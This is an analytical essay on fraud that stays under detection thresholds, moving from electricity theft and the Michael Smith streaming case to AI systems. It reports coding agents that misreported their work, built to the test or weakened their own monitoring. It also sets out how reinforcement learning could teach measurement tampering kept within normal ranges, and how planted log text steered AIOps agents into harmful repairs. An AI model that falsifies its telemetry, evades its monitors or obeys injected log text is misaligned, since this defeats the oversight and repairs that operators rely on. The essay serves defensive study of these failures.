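Machine-learning detectors remain vulnerable to readings designed to mislead them. In experiments, such readings worsened the detection and false-alarm rates of some detectors by about 20%, but worsened those of a combination of three neural networks by only 1–5%. This result is encouraging, but a thief who designs readings specifically for the combined detector could cause a larger loss.

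### A few plays on each of many songs

Streaming services generally set aside a share of their revenue for royalties and divide it in proportion to plays. If the royalty pool is $1 million for 200 million genuine plays, someone who adds 2 million false ones receives about $9,900. A musician who was due $500 gets about $495 and will hardly notice the difference.

The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024) accuses a North Carolina musician of doing this from 2017 to 2024 and obtaining more than $10 million. The details in this part of the section are the prosecutors' allegations, though many come from emails they attribute to Smith.

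Smith allegedly bought email addresses in bulk, paid people to register accounts under invented names, and at times had as many as 10,000 accounts active. He used family plans because they cost less per user. He paid with debit cards in false names and used virtual private networks to hide that the accounts shared a location. Software on rented cloud computers then played his songs continuously.

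In an email to himself in October 2017, Smith counted 1,040 accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day, for 661,440 daily plays. At half a cent per play, he expected around $1.2 million a year.

All those plays would be obvious on one song, but spread over 10,000 songs they come to 66 plays a day each, and over 200,000 songs to about three. Smith's own catalogue was far too small for this, so from 2018 an AI music company supplied him with machine-generated songs, at times thousands a week. He gave them random titles, such as "Zygotic Washstands", and random artist names.

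The emails suggest that he was responding to the platforms' checks. In May 2019 he wrote to a partner, "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down." A month later he reported that they had reached 88 million plays and asked for another 10,000 songs to spread the plays out more. When a song was removed, he could tell that he had exceeded a limit, and he could stay below it by spreading the same number of plays over more songs.

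Checks on individual songs can't prevent this. If each of $N$ songs varies by a standard deviation of $\sigma$ plays a day and the monitor allows $k$ standard deviations, a manipulator who knows the honest counts can add

$$N k \sigma$$

plays in total. If the songs vary independently, a check on their combined count allows only

$$k \sigma \sqrt{N}.$$

With 10,000 songs, a standard deviation of 5 plays and $k = 3$, a manipulator could add up to 150,000 false plays a day if the platform checks each song separately, but only 1,500 if it checks their total. A popular playlist can lift many songs at once, so real songs don't vary independently and the advantage of checking the total would be smaller in practice. The platform also has to know which songs to add together. Grouping them by artist would fail if the artists are invented, but grouping them by royalty recipient would work unless the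 manipulator also uses false payees.

The accounts were much more unusual than the songs. At 636 plays a day, each started a new song every 2 minutes and 16 seconds, day and night. Each would also have generated about $95 a month in royalties, several times the price of a subscription. A limit of 200 plays a day per account would have forced Smith to run more than three times as many accounts for the same income, and registering them was already laborious.

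### Five years of warnings

The first warning came in March 2018, when a distribution company told Smith that one of his songs fitted the usual criteria for streaming abuse, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In October the company said that several platforms had reported abuse and that it planned to remove all his releases. In March 2019 a streaming platform told another of his distributors that it believed he had committed fraud. Smith denied the accusations and demanded proof.

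The 2019 dispute concerned two albums. The indictment mentions no further confrontation until March 2023, by which time Smith was allegedly spreading plays over hundreds of thousands of songs. The gap is consistent with spreading having helped him avoid detection, although prosecutors did not need to list every warning.

In spring 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a non-profit that collects certain royalties from streaming platforms and pays them to songwriters, stopped paying Smith and confronted him. The MLC receives play data from many platforms, so it was well placed to see a songwriter's combined total. The indictment doesn't specify what made the MLC suspicious, but Smith's representatives responded by explaining how he could compose and record so quickly and denying that a computer had written the songs. The size of the catalogue itself had evidently become suspicious,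 because Smith needed so many songs to keep each one inconspicuous that no musician could plausibly have written them all.

Smith's totals were also conspicuous. Prosecutors said at sentencing that his accounts had used family plans to play his songs 80.9 million times on YouTube Music in April 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs*. Taylor Swift's whole catalogue had 9.3 million family-plan plays there that month. At the 2017 rate of 636 plays per account per day, Smith's total would require about 4,200 accounts, which is consistent with the alleged peak of 10,000.

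It is unclear what started the criminal investigation. The indictment shows only that distributors, a platform and the MLC had challenged Smith before prosecutors charged him in September 2024.

### What Smith admitted and what the court decided

Prosecutors charged Smith with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and a money-laundering offence. On 19 March 2026 he pleaded guilty only to the wire-fraud conspiracy, so prosecutors never had to prove the indictment's detailed account at trial. In court he admitted to a "perverse business model" and said that he had betrayed the music community, according to MusicRadar's *I betrayed the music community I care so much about*.

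On 6 October 2026, Judge John Koeltl sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison and two years of supervised release. WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026) calls the prosecution the first federal criminal case of its kind. NDTV's *10,000 Bot Accounts, AI Songs* reports that the judge also ordered Smith to forfeit $8,091,843.64, less than the $10 million in the indictment and the $12 million he had allegedly boasted of in an email. The indictment describes several unnamed co-conspirators, including the head of the AI music company, but Music Business Worldwide reported after the plea that nobody had publicly disclosed their legal status.

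Prosecutors had asked for at least 46 months. The defence wanted probation and argued, as Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?* reports, that the harm to each artist was negligible. That may well be true, but it is partly why the fraud could continue for so long. The shared pool spread the losses so thinly that no single musician had much reason to investigate.

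### Ordinary units and unusual totals

The electricity thief and the streaming fraudster both keep individual figures, such as a household's daily meter readings or a song's play count, within their normal range. The fraud becomes visible when someone else adds up those figures or keeps a separate record. The transformer meter exposes electricity theft, while the streaming fraud was visible in the combined plays of the whole catalogue and in the royalties, which all went to one man.

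The utility has an advantage over a streaming platform because electricity is a physical quantity. If a household uses 10 kWh and reports 4, the missing 6 kWh still pass through the transformer. Smith's accounts did request the songs and the platforms did deliver them, so an independent count of deliveries would have matched the log. The plays falsely implied that a person was listening, which no meter measures directly. A platform has to infer it from account behaviour, payment details and similar evidence, all of which a fraudster can try to imitate.

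A high play count is also weaker evidence of fraud than a gap between the electricity a transformer supplies and the amount its customers' meters record. A real hit can get millions of plays in a month, but a gap at the transformer must come from a leak, a faulty meter or theft. This may partly explain why Smith could respond to accusations for years by demanding proof.

### The schemes that nobody discovers

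Smith's case is unusually well documented because investigators obtained his emails, which they did only because someone had become suspicious. Suspicion also led to the case of a man in Denmark who received an 18-month sentence in March 2024 for using bots to inflate the plays of 689 tracks, which Music Business Worldwide also describes. We can't tell from either case how often such fraud succeeds. Someone who adds a hundredth of Smith's plays through several payees might never appear in any court record, and the known cases don't show that large totals always lead to detection.

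Records of electricity theft have the same gap. A detector trained on known thefts learns only from thieves who were caught, and it may be worst at finding the others. Mashima and Cárdenas had to assume that their 108 customers were honest. They justified this by noting that the readings began immediately after the meters were installed.

Calculating the worst undetected report avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require examples of successful theft. But it gives only the amount a thief could take. To estimate how much thieves actually take, a utility would have to inspect customers chosen at random, including those whose readings look normal.

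## AI systems that can affect their own measurements

The streaming fraudster adjusted his fake plays after platforms removed his songs, at least according to prosecutors. An AI system could adjust in a similar way through training alone, if its reward depends on a log that it can influence. It is easy to run three questions about this together:

- Do AI systems falsify the measurements by which people judge them?
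- Would training teach them to keep the falsified values ordinary?
- Has anyone tested the monitors on data pipelines against a system that does this?

There is decent evidence that AI systems sometimes misreport their results. The evidence that they would learn to stay within a normal range is indirect, and there is hardly any evidence on how well pipeline monitors would work against such systems.

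### Coding agents that misreport their work

Much of the evidence concerns coding agents, language models that edit files and run programs by themselves. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier studies of agents that claimed actions they had not performed, overstated how much their work covered, or fabricated evidence. One of those studies identified false reports from developers' complaints in the logs, so it would miss any that developers believed.

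*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and software on small programming jobs. Each job had a right solution, a shortcut that looked finished, and a check hidden from the agent. The study compared the agent's changes on disk with what it said. In 12 runs, most combinations never reported a shortcut as a finished job, while the coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. Twelve clean runs are only mildly reassuring, because an agent that misreports one job in ten would still produce them 28% of the time.

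*Building to the Test* (2026) describes a score that was accurate but did not measure what the agents were asked to build. The agents had to write a reusable library, which is code that other programs can call, but the score tested a demonstration program. Some agents wrote the working code directly into the demonstration and left the library unused or partly missing. They still got perfect or near-perfect scores, as did agents whose demonstration used the library. In one run where the agent had bypassed the library, disabling it left the score at 29 out of 29, whereas the same change broke 12 of 29 tests in a run where the demonstration used the library. One agent declared its library complete although three parts of it did not exist.

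None of those agents had to alter the score, because the demonstration did pass the tests. Reports from 2026, such as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, also describe agents that weakened the monitoring of AI behaviour or misreported what they had done.

### Measurement tampering in four text datasets

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. For example, a model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests might change the tests. The researchers built four datasets for testing detection methods, without training a model to tamper. The datasets contain texts with yes-or-no measurements, some of which are misleading.

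| Dataset | Text | Measurements | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program in which a robber and a protector act on a vault | The vault's shine, hardness and printed contents | Is the diamond still there? |
| Generated stories | A story about an AI system told to make a profit | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank, and in the transactions | Is the money really in the account? |
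| Text properties | A passage and a list of conditional edits | Whether the edited passage contains positive emotions, predictions and film references | Did the last condition on the list hold? |
| Function correctness | A programming task, its tests and a function | The result of each test | Is the function correct? |

When all the measurements are positive, an example is a "real positive" if the outcome is good and a "fake positive" if it is bad. In one fake positive, a robber replaces a vault's diamond with an equally hard rock, and altered code makes the vault report the right shine and contents. In another, a function that should add two numbers returns twice the first number, but it passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

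Real and fake positives have the same measurements, so a detector must also use the text, which describes how the result came about.

Each dataset has a trusted part, with examples simple enough for people to rule out tampering, and an untrusted part, in which some examples contain tampering but nobody has marked which. The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples. Of the untrusted examples, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives, so one in five apparent successes is false. Roger and colleagues had in mind an AI system that is trained first to imitate people and then with reinforcement learning, after which people may no longer understand what it does.

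Most of their methods start with a language model trained to predict the measurements. To predict them well, the model may have to work out internally whether the diamond is there. The researchers then train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numbers, in one of several ways:

- Probing for evidence of tampering uses examples in which the measurements contradict each other, since a contradiction may come from a failed attempt.
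- Dirtiness probing learns to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, in the hope that the fake ones will look the strangest.
- Probing after concept erasure removes the information about whether all measurements are positive, then trains the probe on trusted examples.

A fourth method, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the model itself and leaves out some untrusted examples when teaching it to predict the combined result.

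Roger and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the diamond programs, four methods clearly beat the simple baselines. The paper describes the gap between these methods and a probe trained on the true outcomes as small in one place and large in another. Probing for evidence of tampering worked best on the stories but was far from perfect. It and dirtiness probing beat the baselines on text properties, but no method did on function correctness.

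Part of the difficulty was that the models predicted some measurements badly. When predicting whether all measurements would be positive, they scored 0.93 for the diamond programs and 0.91 for the stories, on the same kind of scale, but only 0.75 for text properties and 0.80 for functions. A model that can't predict the test results probably doesn't contain much information about whether the function is correct.

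The search for contradictions also depends on tampering that falsifies only some of an example's measurements. In the diamond dataset, 15% of the untrusted examples have some positive and some negative measurements. A system that falsified either all of its measurements or none would leave no such examples to learn from. Roger and colleagues say they put no pressure on the tampering to evade detection, and propose using reinforcement learning to test this later. Their results therefore show how well the methods find tampering that doesn't adapt.

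### What training would reward

Suppose a system gains $g$ from a falsification that the monitor doesn't catch, and pays a penalty $c$ if the monitor catches it, which happens with probability $p$. The average reward is

$$(1-p)\,g - p\,c.$$

If the only penalty for being caught is losing the gain, a falsification worth 10 that the monitor catches 90% of the time yields 1.0 on average, while one worth 2 that it catches 5% of the time yields 1.9. Adding a penalty of 5 for each alarm lowers these averages to −3.5 and 1.65.

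An AI system can learn to manipulate its own measurements without planning to deceive anyone, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned more reward. It can also strengthen behavior that exploits faults nobody knew about. *Discovery of False Data Injection Schemes on Frequency Controllers with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a program trained to disturb a simulated power grid, which in one instance exploited a numerical instability in the simulation.

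The online shop example can show how many false purchases an AI system would learn to add in training. The shop averages 1,000 purchases a day, with a standard deviation of 50 and an alarm above 1,150. Suppose the system earns one point per logged purchase, can add false ones, and can't see the honest count. The table gives the average number of points it would gain from false purchases, first if an alarm only cancels those points, and then if the system also loses 200 points.

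| False purchases a day | Chance of an alarm | Points if an alarm cancels the gain | Points if it also costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 49 | 44 |
| 80 | 8% | 74 | 57 |
| 120 | 27% | 87 | 32 |
| 200 | 84% | 32 | −137 |

Of these four amounts, training would favour 120 without the penalty and 80 with it. The penalty makes the fraud smaller, which is worthwhile, but also harder to notice. Alarms on 8% of days are far more than honest data would produce, so engineers who kept count could still become suspicious. A heavier penalty would make the alarms rarer.

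Discarding a flagged batch, by contrast, neither strengthens nor weakens the behaviour that produced it. In training methods that compare each reward with the average, this has the same effect as giving the batch an average reward. If the average is 1.5, the falsification worth 10 now has an expected reward of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35, and the one worth 2 has an expected reward of about 1.98. Training favours the larger falsification because one in ten gets through and being caught is not penalised. Discarding therefore favours ordinary-looking values only if the monitor catches nearly all of the extreme ones.

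### Why it might not happen

The argument requires that the system can influence the log, and a program that only chooses which shoes to display can't write a purchase record. It may still be able to influence the log indirectly. For example, if the log counts an order as soon as a customer places it, the program could learn to encourage orders that customers later cancel.

Training also strengthens only behaviour that occurs. If a system never tries a false entry, or tries one so rarely that the reward is lost among the rewards for its other actions, training does not reinforce the behaviour.

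Sparse feedback also slows the search for the best number of false purchases. In the shop, adding 80 earns about 25 more points a day than adding 50, but honest sales vary by 50 a day. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly a month at each level. If a business changes its prices and products every week, the system might never get a clear enough signal. But an AI system that is rewarded for each of thousands of conversations a day could learn much faster, and so could one trained in a simulated shop.

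Honest improvement may raise a metric more than falsification does. If better product recommendations add 200 purchases a day to the recorded total and falsification adds 80, training will strengthen the recommendations more. This is a good reason to expect honest improvement early on, when there are many easy gains. But a system can improve its recommendations and also add false purchases, and falsification becomes relatively more attractive as honest gains run out.

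Finally, the alarms may never affect training. If engineers investigate each one and correct the data weeks later, the system gets no signal to keep its measurements within the range that avoids alarms. The danger then is large falsification, which ordinary monitoring is more likely to catch.

### Attackers trained against grid detectors

Power-grid researchers have tested part of this argument in simulations. In *Discovery of False Data Injection Schemes on Frequency Controllers with Reinforcement Learning*, the learning attacker gained nothing by hiding, and its actions were simple enough to be "practically easy to detect".

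In *Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Proactive False Data Injection Detection*, Chen, Nguyen and Hassanaly (2024) added a penalty for being caught. Their attacker could change the control settings of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. Its reward rose the further it pushed the grid's frequency from normal, and fell whenever a defender, another learning program trained at the same time, correctly located the attack. Each simulated attack lasted five seconds on a model grid with ten buses.

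In one set of five training runs, the defender started with no experience, and in another set it started with what a fixed detector had learned from artificial attacks. The researchers then tested the fixed detector on the attacks that had emerged during training.

| Defender during training | Damage score | Accuracy of the fixed detector | Accuracy of the trained defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started with no experience | 34–52 | 36–61% | 63–77% |
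| Started from the fixed detector | 18–22 | 12–33% | 33–46% |

Against the experienced defender, the attacker settled on attacks that did about half the damage and were much harder to locate. Even in the first set of runs, the fixed detector did worst against the two least damaging attackers, with accuracies of 36% and 43%. As the argument about rewards predicts, the attacker learned to hide because of the penalty, without anyone telling it how.

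The experiment had only ten runs, and the attacker altered control settings, not reported readings. The researchers had also instructed it to attack, so the experiment can't show that a system with an ordinary business goal would begin to falsify anything. It does support the narrower claim that a penalty for being detected can push a learning system towards smaller and less visible manipulation.

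Training against the attacker only partly improved the defender. The defender trained from scratch learned to catch the attacks it encountered, but it did worse than the fixed detector against unchanging attacks, except at one bus that the learning attacker had often targeted. Starting the training from the fixed detector solved most of this problem.

Several other groups have trained similar attackers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (2021) describes one that learned to inject false data into a grid's voltage control. *An RL-Based Adaptive Detection Strategy to Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes a detector that learned when to change its own threshold while another program simulated a stealthy attacker. *A Learning Assisted Method for Uncovering Power Grid Generation and Distribution System Vulnerabilities* (2023) reports attacks that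 disturbed a 14-bus grid model despite its anomaly detectors.

Monitors for business data have not been tested in a comparable way. None of the studies and incident reports discussed here documents an AI system falsifying business telemetry to stay within the range a monitor has learned to treat as normal. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because successful cases, like successful human fraud, may never be discovered. Researchers could test this with fairly modest resources by training an agent in a simulated shop, giving it write access to the log, and measuring how much it gains without being detected by an existing monitor.

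### When the AI system is the one deceived

Researchers have more directly studied the reverse situation, in which outsiders manipulate telemetry to attack an AI system. One target is agents that diagnose computer faults from telemetry and propose or carry out repairs.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, showed that an outsider with no special access can steer such an agent. The outsider sends faulty requests to a public website, which logs the errors and some of the requests' text. That text contains a plausible but false explanation of the errors and a harmful "repair", such as reverting to an old version of a program that has known security holes.

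A tighter normal range would not defend against this attack, because the attacker benefits from an alarm. In the tests, more than 100 errors within a minute set off an alert, which made the agent read the logs. The log is also accurate in the sense that somebody did send that text, so an independent record of the requests would match it.

In the peer-reviewed version of the study, Pasquini and colleagues report 180 trials covering two kinds of agent, two language models, three applications and three harmful repairs. The agents adopted the attacker's repair in 90% of trials. The rate was 97% for a social network, 92% for an online shop and 82% for a hotel-booking system, which logged outsiders' text only in a distorted form. A separate language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand.

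The attack needed the false diagnosis to work. In the setting where their own attack had been easiest, the researchers replaced the diagnosis with ten standard texts that try to override an agent's instructions. Every attack then failed, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of the runs.

The older model, GPT-4o, adopted the harmful repair in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 84%. Both are well behind the models of late 2026, so the attack may now succeed much less often, but an outsider can try repeatedly and needs only one success.

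The researchers' defence, AIOpsShield, removes outsiders' text before the agent reads it. Before deployment, it sends a unique marker through every public entry point it can find and creates templates for the telemetry entries where the marker appears. In later telemetry, it replaces the text in the marked fields with neutral labels such as "User#12", always using the same label for the same text so that the agent can still detect repetition. It needed 84 templates for the social network, 132 for the shop and 12 for the hotel system.

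Pasquini and colleagues found that none of the attacks succeeded with AIOpsShield in place, and that the agents still did their normal work about as well. However, they reran the same attacks and didn't design new ones to get around the defence. Attackers could still use any entry point that the setup missed, and possibly log entries without a regular structure. AIOpsShield also removes only text, so if someone falsified the number of errors, the agent would presumably still use the false count.

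Intruders can also mislead the AI agents that investigate them by planting text in logs. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, point out that intruders choose some of the text in cloud logs, including file names, and the cloud provider records it word for word. Their agent completely reconstructed nine of ten test intrusions. It groups events using only the fields that the provider fills in, but the prototype still lacks the protection against planted text that they consider necessary for real use.

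Forged records can also mislead an agent without any planted instructions. *HunterAgent* (2026) tests an attacker who knows how the investigating agent works and adds false network records equal to 5% of the real ones. The false records cut the precision of the agent's reconstructions by 8.7 percentage points, to 81.7%. Comparing several kinds of record reduced the damage.

Telemetry planted by an attacker could influence what an AI system learns as well as what it does on one occasion. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often they have worked in the past. An attacker reports false failures for a secure library and false successes for a malicious one, and the agent starts recommending the malicious one.

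The false reports would not have to look unusual. Suppose the secure library has 1,000 honest reports, 980 of them successes, and the monitor accepts any success rate above 95%. An attacker can add 31 false failures, which lowers the rate from 98% to just over 95%. If the malicious library has a reported rate of 97%, that library would then rank first, and the monitor would accept both rates.

Zhang and colleagues recommend checking whether a single source supplies too many of the results. If an attacker sent all 31 failures from one account, that account would supply about 60% of the library's 51 reported failures and should stand out, but 31 accounts with one failure each would not.

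## Safeguards that do not rely on the data looking normal

Thirty-one false failure reports from 31 accounts can look exactly like genuine chance failures, and no check on the reports themselves will reliably expose them. A company can still protect itself by limiting who writes the records, making later changes to them visible, and comparing a random sample with what really happened.

### Separating the event from its record

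Suppose an AI sales agent takes orders for the online shop. The shop can let the agent request a sale but have a payment service record it, and only when the money arrives. If the agent has no write access to the log, it can't invent purchases, relabel page views or edit the daily total. Companies have long divided duties among employees in the same way. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of payments, which one employee approves and another carries out.

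Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, now recommends this separation for AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that compromised agents may alter logs and advises developers to assign reading, coordinating and acting to different agents. S2i2's commentary on the guidance, *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own*, lists a stricter rule that the part of the network where agents run should have no write access to logs.

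Common software doesn't yet work this way. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running AI agents. In all of them, only the harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, wrote the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The best three kept a log that allows only additions, but the harness wrote that too.

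The researchers then kept a separate ledger outside the harness, recording every message to and from the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. They compared this ledger with the harness's own record. Entries found only in the ledger had been omitted from the record, and entries found only in the record had been fabricated or rewritten. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, but it found real omissions in 15 of them, where one popular harness had dropped some of the model's requests without noting it.

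It also mattered where the second writer recorded its data. In another test, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the result reached the model or the record, so the ledger of messages contained the false pass too. The ledger of programs had stored the test program's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where the harness had a failure to hide. For the same reason, a bank's list of payments is more useful to the shop than a second copy of what the agent said.

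The separation requires extra storage and work. As the researchers stored it, the ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records checked against it, and someone other than the agent's developers should run it. Their runs lasted seven minutes at most, so the total overhead could be much higher for an agent that works for days.

Someone who can't write to the log may still be able to change how its entries are interpreted. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who edits the settings so that a "page not found" response counts as a success. The agent therefore must not have write access to the log, the definition of a purchase, or the monitor's settings.

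### Real purchases that are worth nothing

Separated recording doesn't help when the agent causes a real event that has no value. Suppose 1,000 customers order on an ordinary day and 50 later get a refund. An agent rewarded for every order starts telling hesitant customers to order now and return the shoes if they change their minds. Orders rise to 1,200 and refunds to 300, so orders that aren't refunded fall from 950 to 900. The log shows a 20% increase in orders, and the bank confirms every payment.

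ASD (2026) calls this kind of behaviour specification gaming, or technically achieving an objective while going against the user's intention. The agency was responding to a reported incident in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its task (GovTech Review, *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*), and a log of that removal would have been accurate.

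The shop can respond by counting only purchases that have not been refunded or returned after 60 days, using the bank's refund records and the warehouse's own scans of returned goods. This removes the reward for temporary orders, but the agent now has to wait two months to learn how well it did, which slows its training. A real drop in sales also takes longer to appear. The agent might also learn that it can increase its reward by delaying refunds until day 61. An independent record can confirm that an event took place, but people still have to decide which events the agent should be rewarded for.

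### What a hash chain proves

A manipulator may also alter records after the event, for instance once an investigation begins. A hash chain makes such changes visible. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same code. In the notation of Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, the code for entry $i$ is

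$$C_i = H(C_{i-1} \,\|\, X_i),$$

where $X_i$ is the new entry, $C_{i-1}$ the code of the previous one, $H$ the hash function, and $\|$ means joining two texts together. With three purchases and invented two-character codes, the log grows as follows:

1. The software joins a fixed starting value to "order 1, $80" and gets the code 4f.
2. It joins 4f to "order 2, $60" and gets c2.
3. It joins c2 to "order 3, $95" and gets 9a.

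If someone later changes order 2 to $600, the second step gives a different code, say 71, and the third step no longer gives 9a. An auditor who holds a copy of 9a can detect the change without having seen the original orders.

The auditor's copy is essential because someone who controls the whole log can change order 2 and recalculate every later code. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do. The system therefore lets operators store the latest code in an outside medium that allows only additions, and the paper acknowledges that only such a copy can reveal a complete rewrite. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator runs the log alone. Dai and colleagues reduced the need for that trust by getting the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, all of which matched their ledger exactly.

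Researchers have designed protections for logs against different attackers. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method for a logging computer that an intruder captures at some point. The intruder cannot read the entries written before the capture, or change or destroy them without detection. Crosby and Wallach assumed that the log's operator may be dishonest from the start, so outside auditors have to keep checking the log.

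A simple chain makes those checks slow because an auditor can't skip any entries. Proving that one event belongs to a log of 80 million could require 800 megabytes of data. Crosby and Wallach arranged the codes in a tree. The software hashes each entry, then pairs of codes, then pairs of those results, until a single code remains. A proof needs roughly one code from each of the tree's 27 levels, or about 3 kilobytes. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, has since used this kind of tree at internet scale.

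None of this shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If order 2 never took place, its code will always be as valid as any other. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious client "could insert garbage". Dai and colleagues tested this by giving a harness a hash chain and making it write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain verified all 28 records as intact, but the outside ledger exposed every one as false.

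High detection rates reported for newer systems may cover only tampering with data the system has already received. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) reports that its system detected all 500 hostile changes in a test, but these were changes to stored records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that its system guarantees the integrity of the events it receives but does not aim to ensure that it receives them all.

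A chain can still hinder a manipulator who waits for the true total each evening and then adds false orders to raise it. If the shop sends the latest code to an outside party every hour, an order dated 10:00 but added at 22:00 will appear in the wrong place in the log. The manipulator has to add false orders before knowing the day's true total, or add them all in the last hour, when a check on hourly sales might detect them.

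Calculating the codes takes little compute, but keeping the entries can be expensive. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers, codes and labels with pointers to the full content, because logging everything becomes expensive over long runs. Privacy requests are also difficult to handle, since customers may ask a shop to delete their data and a chain exposes deletions. In aiAuthZ, the codes cover only a fingerprint of the content, so the operator can erase the content and the chain still verifies.

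Logging rules do not yet specify who should write the record. Zhao points out that the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for certain products. The Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system. Zhao proposes that future guidance call for every operator to name a second writer for each kind of consequential action and routinely compare the two records.

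### Random audits against the real event

When the shop can't check every record independently, it can check a random sample thoroughly. For a purchase, that might mean finding the payment at the bank and the delivery at the courier. If a share $f$ of the records is false, one randomly chosen record is genuine with probability $1-f$. The chance that $n$ independent choices are all genuine is $(1-f)^n$, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

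$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

With 1% false records and 300 audits, this is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%.

| Share of false records | Chance of finding one in 100 audits | Chance of finding one in 300 audits | Audits needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

Three hundred audits work about as well for a log of 30 million purchases as for one of 30,000. If each audit takes 15 minutes, 300 take 75 hours, which is little work for a large company. Auditing takes much more work if even a tiny share of false records would do serious damage, because detecting a share one-tenth as large takes ten times as many audits.

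The fraud that the daily limit allows would be easy to find this way. Adding 4,500 false purchases to 30,000 real ones makes 13% of the log false, and 25 audits would have a 97% chance of finding at least one, whether or not the daily totals looked normal. But a sample from the log can't reveal events that are missing from it, such as an electricity thief's unreported consumption. As Zhao explains, auditors look for omissions by starting from an outside record and tracing its entries into the books.

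The auditors must draw the sample after the records are fixed. If the manipulator knows beforehand which order numbers the auditors will check, he can put the false orders under other numbers, and the auditors will find none. If the log can still be changed after the draw, he can delete the false orders in the sample, about three on average, and keep the other 297. With a hash chain, the shop can prevent this by sending the latest code to the auditors at the end of the month, before they draw random numbers. Crosby and Wallach likewise insist that every log state the operator commits to must have some chance of being audited, since the operator could otherwise tamper with the entries it covers.

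### Small slices and auditors who can be fooled

Concentrating the fraud in one part of the log reduces the chance of detection if the auditors sample only some days, but not if they sample from the whole log. Suppose the month's log contains 30,000 purchases, 300 of them false and all on one day. A random sample of 300 from the whole month has a 95% chance of including at least one false purchase. If the auditors save effort by picking three days at random and checking 100 purchases from each, they have only a 10% chance of picking the day with the false purchases.

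Fraud can also be a small share of the shop's log but a large share of one partner's purchases. If a partner website claims commission on 100 purchases and 50 are invented, under 0.2% of the whole log is false, and auditing 300 purchases from the whole log has a 39% chance of finding an invented one. Auditing ten of that partner's purchases would find at least one 99.9% of the time. The shop could audit ten purchases from each of its 50 partners, which takes 500 audits.

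A single false order worth $24,000 is even harder to find, because a sample of 300 orders has a 1% chance of including it. But if the month's sales total $2.4 million, the shop can pick 300 of those dollars at random and check the orders they belong to. The false order accounts for 1% of the dollars, so the chance of sampling it rises to 95% again.

The formula also assumes that an auditor recognises a false record on seeing it. If this happens only with probability $d$, the chance falls to

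$$1-(1-fd)^n.$$

Dai and colleagues measured something close to $d$ when they asked people and language models whether records of agents' work had been altered. A majority of three human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the genuine ones. The best model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the genuine ones. With $d = 0.37$ and 1% of the records false, 300 audits have a 67% chance of flagging at least one false record. The auditors would also flag about 30 genuine records, so they could easily overlook a false one among them.

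Those readers mostly had to rely on the harness's account, like an auditor who reads the entry for an order and judges whether it seems plausible. Checking the payment with the bank should give a much higher $d$, but $d$ can still be zero for some frauds. If the auditor phones customers and an accomplice answers, every false order passes, however large the sample.

### Keeping thresholds secret or random

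A manipulator who knows an alarm limit can stop just below it, so defenders may want to keep the limit secret. Attackers can also exploit predictable investigations. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) gives the example of a system that investigates only attacks on its most valuable targets, so an attacker can go after moderately valuable ones without being investigated.

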